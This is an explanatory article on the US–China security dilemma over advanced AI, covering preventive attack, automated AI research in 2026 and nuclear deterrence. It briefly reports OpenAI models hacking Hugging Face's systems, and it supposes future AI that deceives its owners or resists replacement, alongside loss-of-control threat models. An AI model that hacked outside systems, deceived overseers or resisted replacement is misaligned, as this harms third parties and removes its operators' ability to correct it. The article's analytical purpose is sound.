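# The Security Dilemma Over Advanced AI: Why a Rival's Project Can Look Threatening Whether or Not It Is Controlled

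## What a security dilemma is and how advanced AI raises one

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. All of them can end up less safe than when they started, even if none meant the others harm. International relations scholars have used the idea since the early 1950s to explain arms races and some wars. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to the United States and China. They worry that one government could come to see the other's leading AI project as a danger to its survival, and sabotage or bomb it before it succeeds.

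### Origins of the idea

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He started from the fact that no authority above states protects them from one another. A state that cannot rule out an attack gathers power to be safe. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the new power is for, so they gather power too, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears. Herz did not think the process depended on people being aggressive by nature. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in *History and Human Relations* (1951), put more weight on psychology. He observed that a government feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the fear it causes in others. Because it knows it means no harm, it takes the other side's arming as a sign of bad intent.

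The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard modern form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He pointed out that many of the ways a state protects itself also threaten its neighbours, because the same army or fleet can be used for both defence and attack. He argued that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when observers cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

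The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how a security dilemma works. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, persuaded the Reichstag to pass navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that committed the country to a large battle fleet. He reasoned that Britain would hesitate to attack or bully a state whose navy could cripple the Royal Navy even while losing. Germans could see such a fleet as protection. But Britain imported much of its food and kept a small army, so a hostile fleet across the North Sea threatened it with starvation or invasion. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other afloat. Germany started building ships of the same type and sped up its programme in 1908, and in 1909 the British government committed itself to eight more such ships. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, argued in a 1907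 memorandum that London need not decide whether Germany was deliberately seeking dominance, because a Germany with the strongest army in Europe and a fleet to match would be just as dangerous if it had drifted into that position.

Historians disagree about how well this case fits the theory. Tirpitz did design the fleet as leverage against Britain, so British alarm was at least partly justified. The race had also cooled by 1914, when war broke out over other disputes. Governments in the middle of a race have less evidence than historians do, and they must judge whether a rival is arming out of fear or ambition. The two look much alike from outside, but restraint calms a fearful rival and encourages an ambitious one.

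### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state that feels threatened by a rival's growing strength may consider one of two quite different kinds of first strike.

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Iraq, which had no nuclear weapon, from getting one.

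A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes a rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air raid on Egypt in June 1967. Israeli leaders said they expected the forces Egypt had massed in Sinai to attack, though historians still argue over how imminent an attack was.

A pre-emptive attacker believes that war is coming anyway and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker acts on a forecast and starts a war that might never have come. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, suggested a preventive attack to King Edward VII, who thought he was mad. Fisher wanted to destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. International lawyers make a similar distinction, and many accept self-defence against an imminent attack but far fewer accept it against a possible one.

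Writers on AI often blur preventive and preemptive attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known proposal in this field, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. They call this "preventive sabotage" in their abstract. Elsewhere they warn that a giant American AI facility would be open to "preemptive attack", but they describe China acting before the project gives the United States control over China. On the strict definitions that attack is also preventive, as is almost any strike on a data centre to keep a rival from building a more powerful system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more careful and write of preventive war.

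### The AI terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They say superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility.

Many people expect advanced AI to arrive through automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems, with little or no human labour. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully autonomous version an "intelligence recursion" to distinguish it from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it, which would nominally supply the labour of a million researchers. They do not assume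 that progress would rise in proportion to the labour, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if automated AI research kept speeding itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s. Automation alone does not guarantee it, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose that the supply of computer chips stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Each doubling of the AI's ability will take less time than the last if doubling the total research effort spent so far more than doubles that ability, and more time if it less than doubles it. Nobody has measured this return well enough to know which would happen, and philosophers such as David Thorstad have argued that an explosion is unlikely.

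Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, to include an individual deliberately releasing a dangerous system, and governments and firms gradually handing over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. The case that matters most between rival states is an accident in which automated research advances faster than its safeguards and its owners cannot bring it back under control.

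A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while their nuclear weapons still protected them from the worst outcomes. Only what they call a "strategic monopoly", in which adversaries lose even that protection, amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

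### Why these prospects create a dilemma

Herz's conditions apply to AI with little adjustment. No authority can order Washington or Beijing to open its data centres or halt a training run. The means are also ambiguous. A hall of AI chips that serves office software in the morning could run automated researchers in the afternoon, and those researchers could work on medicines or on missile defence. Observers of the naval race could count hulls, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, can't be counted that way, and the tests meant to measure its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments with the same evidence may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

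American statements give Beijing some reason for alarm. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Donald Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An American official may mean by this that a free country should stay ahead of an authoritarian one, but a Chinese planner has to allow for the possibility that it means domination. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but American officials cannot be sure of this, and Chinese policy could change faster than they could find out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that a rival's project would threaten other states whether or not its owners kept it under control.

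### How far automated AI research had gone by late 2026

The urgency of this security dilemma depends partly on how close anyone has come to automating AI research. Until autumn 2026, almost everything outsiders knew about that progress came from the developers.

In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software. That figure shows little about how much of the research AI does, since a person may still decide what the code is for. In September, Anthropic tried to measure the research as well in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rating its research and engineering tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where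 AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude led 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. In more than 90 percent of it, Claude at least did large pieces under close direction. It had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. Around 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were running on the company's main internal platform at a time. Other software checked their actions and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers.

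Anthropic reported these figures about itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks of its own. The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how much it speeds up development. If the remaining tasks are the slow ones, AI could lead a quarter of the work and hardly shorten the time to the next model.

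OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in early September. It claimed to have reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes it as "making strong progress" towards that goal. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

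The first substantial outside check came on 5 November from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, which had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It cautioned that the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, again with much uncertainty.

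Most of that help still consisted of assisting human researchers. METR also noted that its estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It gave very little weight to polls in which employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. It studied only Anthropic, so its estimate does not show how quickly OpenAI, Google or any Chinese laboratory is moving.

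Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable precaution for a company with competitors, but it means a foreign government knows that an American laboratory has doubled its pace without knowing how.

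That government would not have learned much from the products on sale either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models can still argue that the rate of progress has changed little apart from a single jump. The case for a sustained acceleration rests on models that Anthropic had not released.

During the autumn, Anthropic changed its position on whether it had reached a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a second amendment, filed on 10 November, declared the threshold met. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on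 what current models had done. A technical document dated the day before put its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. METR thought the company might have been late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

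On this evidence, AI was substantially speeding up AI research in at least one American company by November 2026, while people still directed the work. That is well short of an intelligence explosion, but an observer abroad would have trouble telling how far short. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Between those two situations, as the rival's AI grows more capable, a government would have to decide with poor information when, if ever, the project becomes a reason to attack.

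## Why a rival's project can look threatening whether or not it stays under control

The best-known argument for stopping a rival's AI project does not depend on how careful the rival is. Hendrycks and colleagues make it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and it runs in four steps:

1. A rival state succeeds in building superintelligence.
2. The rival either loses control of the system or keeps it.
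3. If it loses control, the system endangers every state. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful, it can use the system to subdue the others.
4. An observer's survival is at risk either way, so the observer acts to stop the project before it succeeds.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps must accept that the observer is in danger. But sabotage has its own drawbacks and risks, so to act on that danger, the observer must also think that waiting would be worse.

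Small differences in wording change how much the argument claims. The most compact version, in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, says that a state that keeps control of its AI "could undermine" its rivals' security. This is a fairly weak claim, since governments put up with many things that could undermine their security. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger claim, about survival, but only where "the AI is powerful", and much of the dispute is about that condition.

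Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the same week as the strategy, argues that if Beijing came close to building a superintelligence that could improve itself, the United States would face an existential threat whether or not Beijing could control it. The United States might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Xi Jinping would have the same reason to threaten an American project, and so would Vladimir Putin, whose country has little chance of building one first.

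Both fears predate the argument that combines them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a race in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists reduced damage from conflict over the race as a benefit of collaboration. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom in suggesting that a state might risk war over a rival's intelligence explosion. Three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that China and Russia would rationally see an American superintelligence project as an existential threat. They also argued that a system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would threaten its own builder if it escaped control. They were warning Washington, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use similar reasoning to predict what rivals will do.

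In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimates about a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by six months or more. These are one researcher's judgements. He also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not see the danger until late.

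### When a rival's success at safety reassures

A short calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose the rival's project is going to succeed. Let *c* be the chance that the rival keeps control, and *L* the observer's loss if it does not. Let *a* be the chance that the rival uses a controlled system to dominate the observer, and *D* the observer's loss in that case. The observer's expected loss is then:

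(1 − *c*)*L* + *c*·*a*·*D*

The table compares a suspicious observer with a trusting one. The numbers are illustrative, with *L* set at 100 and *D* at 80 on an arbitrary scale.

| Chance that the rival keeps control (*c*) | Suspicious observer (*a* = 0.6) | Trusting observer (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 53.2 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 48 | 8 |

If the rival goes from an even chance of controlling its AI to certainty, the suspicious observer's expected loss falls from 74 to 48, which still leaves it plenty to fear, while the trusting observer's falls from 54 to 8. The technical improvement is the same in both cases, so how much it reassures an observer depends on *a*, which is a judgement about the rival's intentions and power.

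People who disagree about *c* can still agree that a rival's project is dangerous, which is much of the argument's appeal. At one extreme, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives AI developers almost no chance of keeping control. If so, *c* is close to zero, *a* drops out, and it makes no difference which country builds the system. At the other extreme, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, restate the argument without loss of control, so that it depends entirely on what they call the "world domination premise". Hendrycks and colleagues describe loss of control as "the default", which is already reason enough for alarm. The domination half of their argument matters more for governments that have more faith in a rival's engineers to keep control.

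Better control can make an observer feel less safe. Suppose the observer expects a loss of control to be a damaging accident that people could contain, and sets *L* at 30. With *a* at 0.6, its expected loss rises from 39 to 48 as *c* goes from 0.5 to 1. The observer would then prefer the rival's safety research to fail, which would be a terrible mistake if *L* turned out to be 100.

There are serious arguments for a high value of *a*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers to critics of the strategy, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney adds that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, and that nobody could hold it to a promise once international pressure no longer constrained it. Some American statements add to this fear. Katzke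 and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of using military superiority in AI to bring about an "eternal 1991". People in Moscow and Beijing remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Americans have a similar worry about China, where Xi has gathered great power and would face few checks on how he used a lead in AI.

Delaney also gives reasons for a lower value. Even a state that could defeat any rival might lose a lot by doing so. A confrontation with China could draw resources away from a booming American economy and sacrifice the gains from trade, and if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, American cities would be at risk. He therefore distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let the United States get its way with negligible losses. A Chinese planner might reply that the United States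 could make demands without fighting, and that China would have to weigh each one knowing that it would lose a war.

The formula treats *a* and *c* as separate, but one can affect the other. A state that wants AI weapons needs to control them, so better control may make domination more tempting. But a government that slows down and lets outsiders inspect its work offers some evidence of both care and restraint.

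### What would calm the observer

Loss of control would hurt the builder as well as everyone else, so both governments want *c* to be high. Each can therefore gain from the other's safety research even if they agree on little else. But the builder may accept odds that the observer would refuse, because both face the risk and only the builder could win the prize. This applies to allies too. An ally that put *a* at zero would still have an expected loss of 50 when *c* is 0.5, which supports AI Frontiers' claim that a bid for superintelligence would alarm even a state's friends.

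A government that uses advanced AI to dominate another country gains what that country loses. A government planning this has strong reasons to hide it, and one with no such plan has trouble proving that it has none.

Different evidence is therefore relevant to each fear. An observer worried about loss of control could be reassured by outside tests of whether the system obeys, candid reports of accidents, or a demonstration that its operators can shut it down. None of this would show whether the rival means to use the system against others, and a demonstration that a military AI follows orders perfectly might make that fear worse. An observer worried about domination would look at the size of the rival's lead, whether the observer's own nuclear forces could still retaliate, and any limits on what the rival can do with its AI.

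Delaney mentions one such limit. The United States could write a rule into the specification for its AI's behaviour that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also need a way to verify that the rule existed and that the AI obeyed it. And an AI that resisted its owners' attempts to replace it would be partly out of their control, so a rule meant to ease the fear of domination could add to the fear of losing control.

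### How the case for racing undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman respond to the argument that building superintelligence first is the safe course because a rival's would be so dangerous. In what they call an internal critique, they examine what else follows from the assumptions people use to justify a race, without claiming that those assumptions are true. One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, their term for much the same thing as a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and put survival first.

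On these assumptions, a state that races invites attack, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to strike before the project is finished. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Rivals that did not understand what was coming might not attack, but they would not be racing either, so the state would have little reason to race. The state might try to keep its progress secret, but that would be hard because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. The state would lose its lead if rivals could steal the research, but preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

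Under the same assumptions, losing control would be both worse and more likely. A system that could overpower every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped. To gain that much power, it would also have to outclass rival AI systems, which suggests that its abilities would grow extremely fast. Methods of control that worked on one version might fail on a far more capable successor, leaving little time to develop new ones. Katzke and Futerman accept that a front-runner could pull ahead gradually, but they think this is less likely to end in a decisive advantage, because rivals would notice and the technology would spread.

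Even a country that won the race and fully controlled its system could lose what it wanted to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup far easier, and that a secret, hurried project would leave little room for democratic oversight.

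The critique applies most strongly to people who want to race because they think superintelligence will be decisive. It applies less to those who want a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman say need not involve a race to superintelligence. They also overreach when they conclude that the probability of losing control is high. Their reasoning shows only that a faster race makes it more likely, and earlier they decline to take a position on how likely it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime.

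One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a government might still race. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds the superintelligence, accepting a 10 percent risk of disaster to avoid a 20 percent risk of an outcome it considers equally bad.

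The example corresponds to setting *a* to 1 and *D* equal to *L* in the formula. Less extreme values can reverse the decision. With *L* at 100, *D* at 80 and China's chance of keeping control at 90 percent, as before, the United States faces an expected loss of 10 if it builds and a fifth of (10 + 72*a*) if it holds back. Building is the better choice only if *a* is above about 0.56. An American government that thought Chinese domination less likely than that would do better to hold back even without an agreement, and the risk of war would strengthen the case for restraint. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which both states would choose restraint if each could rely on the other to do the same.

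### Outcomes the argument leaves out

Keeping control and losing it are the only two possibilities if the project produces superintelligence and control is all or nothing. Neither is certain.

A rival might gain only a modest lead. An article in Lawfare points out that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of an AI race will not "rule the world". The winner might spy more effectively, win more export orders and bargain harder. If that is the worst a controlled system can do, *D* might be 10, and even the suspicious observer would expect to lose only 6 once control was certain. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this case with their condition that the AI be powerful. The danger then comes from the size of the rival's lead, which the observer has to estimate from abroad.

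Several countries might also reach superintelligence at about the same time. Delaney argues that no single threshold determines whether one country can dominate the others. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, the United States is unlikely to be able to disempower China, even if it reaches a given threshold a week earlier. But each additional project adds another chance of losing control. If three projects each have a 90 percent chance of keeping control, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three keep control is about 73 percent.

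Control can also be partial. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but the company could still pause training afterwards. A future system might obey its owners on most matters and deceive them on a few, or serve one faction of a government against the rest. The same system could then harm an observer twice, first when its owners used it as a weapon and later when it escaped their control. The formula would understate this danger because it treats the two harms as alternatives.

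Finally, the project may fail. If the observer gives it a one-in-five chance of success, an expected loss of 74 falls to about 15, and a war to prevent it becomes much harder to justify. But a failed attempt could still do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which an American project outpaces China and keeps control of an intelligence recursion but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

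## Whether a controlled system could give one state decisive advantage

If a rival keeps control of its AI, how much other states should fear it depends on whether it could then dominate them. Most accounts of how this might happen follow the same sequence. A state that leads in AI automates its research, and its lead grows. It uses the lead to develop new weapons or new ways of breaking into computers, then uses these to disarm its nuclear rivals before they catch up. A state that completed only part of this sequence might still be very powerful, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

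### How far automated research could widen a lead

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a tenfold speed-up in AI research as a modest estimate of what 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would achieve, but even that may be too high.

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run that takes six weeks on a given set of chips. Suppose that a tenth of the development time for a new model goes into runs that nobody can shorten. Infinitely fast researchers could then speed up development by ten times at most. If the share is 30 percent, the limit is 3.3 times.

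The copies also need chips, and a chip that is running a virtual researcher cannot train a new model at the same time. If a laboratory of 1,000 people gained the labour of a million without buying more hardware, each researcher would have less than a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. Economists often model this crowding by assuming that, when equipment stays fixed, output grows with labour raised to some power. A thousand times the labour produces ten times the progress if that power is one third, but only about twice the progress if it is one tenth.

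Past progress in AI relied heavily on better and more plentiful hardware. According to *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), the largest models now take more than ten billion times as much computing to build as those of 2010. A laboratory trying to fit a decade of progress into a year could not add chips nearly that fast. Most of its gains would have to come from better ideas, and research into those has diminishing returns. If each year's worth of progress needs half as much research again as the one before, doing ten times the usual research in a year yields a little over four years of progress.

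AI systems doing research might loosen all these limits by choosing better experiments, learning more from small ones and writing code that gets more out of each chip. METR's findings at Anthropic do not settle whether they could, because people were still directing the work.

Even a large speed-up may not produce a lasting lead. Suppose one state is six months ahead and begins to work ten times as fast. After six months it will be five years ahead, measured at the old pace. But if its rival then automates research equally well, the rival will reach each milestone six months after the leader does. The leader will have an enormous advantage at any given moment, and six months to exploit each discovery before its rival has it too.

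### How big the American lead is and how long it might last

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI vary. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article published later that year in The Cipher Brief, puts the gap at two to three months, down from more than a year, but cites no measurement.

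Such comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test. American laboratories had more capable unreleased models by autumn 2026, so the real gap could be wider, though Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models. A gap measured in months also doesn't show how many copies of a model each country can run. Pruet and colleagues therefore propose tracking "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. They also propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect its country's chips to a national purpose in an emergency.

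Leads in AI have been hard to keep. Companies copy each other's methods, researchers change jobs, and Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have the whole model at once. Secrecy would be especially hard for an American crash programme because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. The United States might also try to steal a Chinese system. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

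Automation could make a lead easier to protect. A laboratory where AI does most of the research needs fewer people who know its methods, and those methods may change too fast for a thief to keep up. If research moved ten times faster, a model stolen three months ago would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A country that stole the model could still use it to automate its own research, but its supply of chips would limit how many copies it could run. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run about a tenth as many. American export controls on chips could therefore matter more after a theft than before it.

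A lead matters most if AI improves in jumps. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between capability rising gradually as developers spend more and capability jumping at some threshold. They observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so whoever crosses one threshold first may soon cross others. Delaney holds that no single threshold would be decisive, as does the Cipher Brief article. The record so far supports this view, since American companies have crossed many thresholds first without leaving their Chinese competitors behind. But nobody has yet tested it with fully automated research.

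### From a lead in AI to national power

A country that reached AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth, power or influence, and CNAS cautions that this could sometimes prove unworkable. It proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the global information environment
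- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Either country could lose power through these effects as well as gain it. The political effects, for instance, could weaken a leader, and CNAS wants Washington to cushion AI's impact on society to preserve cohesion at home.

Economic growth alone would not let one nuclear power conquer another. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction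 in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a state with a smaller army can win if it cares more about the outcome.

A state could in principle bypass a rival's nuclear weapons by controlling information. If its AI could persuade a large majority of the rival's people to accept whatever it wanted, the rival would have no real defence. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less trusting, as social media already have.

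That leaves new weapons as the most likely route to a decisive advantage. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm within hours, but a state would still have to build the factories, test the drones, train the crews and persuade its armed forces to change their plans. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that how well a military absorbs AI matters more than the technology itself. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, so it might turn a good design into hardware faster than a country with better AI but fewer factories.

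Because cyberweapons don't have to be built in factories, a state whose AI could find every vulnerability in an enemy's military networks while fixing its own might gain a large advantage within days. Fearon accepts that this could make conventional attacks much more effective for a while, though he does not know whether this scenario is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had the same ability, it might slightly favour peace, because no commander could trust complex systems to work when needed.

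### Whether new weapons could defeat nuclear retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote on AI and deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. They argue that even a state with a massive lead in AGI cannot fully impose its will on a nuclear rival that keeps this capability. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, gives the example of the United States, which is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but still cannot dictate to it.

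A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. By outside estimates, China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025. If an American strike destroyed 95 percent of them and missile defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, three would still get through. Even if the strike destroyed 99 percent and the defences stopped 98 percent of the rest, the United States would run about a one-in-nine risk of losing a city. It would also still face Russia's nuclear arsenal. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reserves the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a state that can disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage.

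Pimpale thinks AI could let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a strike. In his view, nuclear arsenals have been safe only because finding and destroying all of them would be prohibitively expensive, not because any law of physics protects them. Fearon thinks such a strike is too complicated for any attacker to be confident of success, however capable its AI.

Missile submarines survive because they are hard to find. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), satellite radar can sometimes pick up the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Neither method can track a submarine continuously. An attacker would need underwater drones for that, and these still struggle to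 operate by themselves.

Faster research could change this within the lifetime of today's fleets. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment.

The defender could use decoys or put more of its weapons on other platforms. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A lake would keep out hostile drones and warships, although satellites could still watch it.

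China and Russia carry some of their missiles on mobile launchers, vehicles that they can disperse in a crisis. The United States has none. Pimpale imagines radar satellites hunting submarines, and the same satellites could also look for mobile launchers. The launchers are easy to destroy once found, but the attacker has to know where each one is when the warhead arrives.

Decoys and random movement make this much harder. No AI can predict a commander's private coin toss, though it may see where the vehicle goes afterwards. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining data from so many sensors, while the enemy is using deception, may be a problem no computer could solve in time.

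An attacker with good missile defences does not have to destroy all of its rival's missiles in a first strike, because it can intercept the few that survive. Pimpale describes tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit, an idea that the United States dropped after the Cold War because of its cost. A defender that pays $10 million to stop a $1 million missile loses a spending race, but it would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. Fearon replies that the rival could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also restore deterrence without missiles, by sending underwater drones into ports or smuggling small nuclear bombs into the country, though hiding nuclear weapons in an adversary's cities would be extremely dangerous.

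An attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The defender can keep its most important systems off any outside network and send orders in codes printed on paper. Fearon expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before communications returned. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the officers, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be the victim's biggest worry by then. Pimpale also thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright. AI might still confuse them or delay a response, which matters because missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes. Silos would be especially vulnerable to a delay because their positions are fixed and known.

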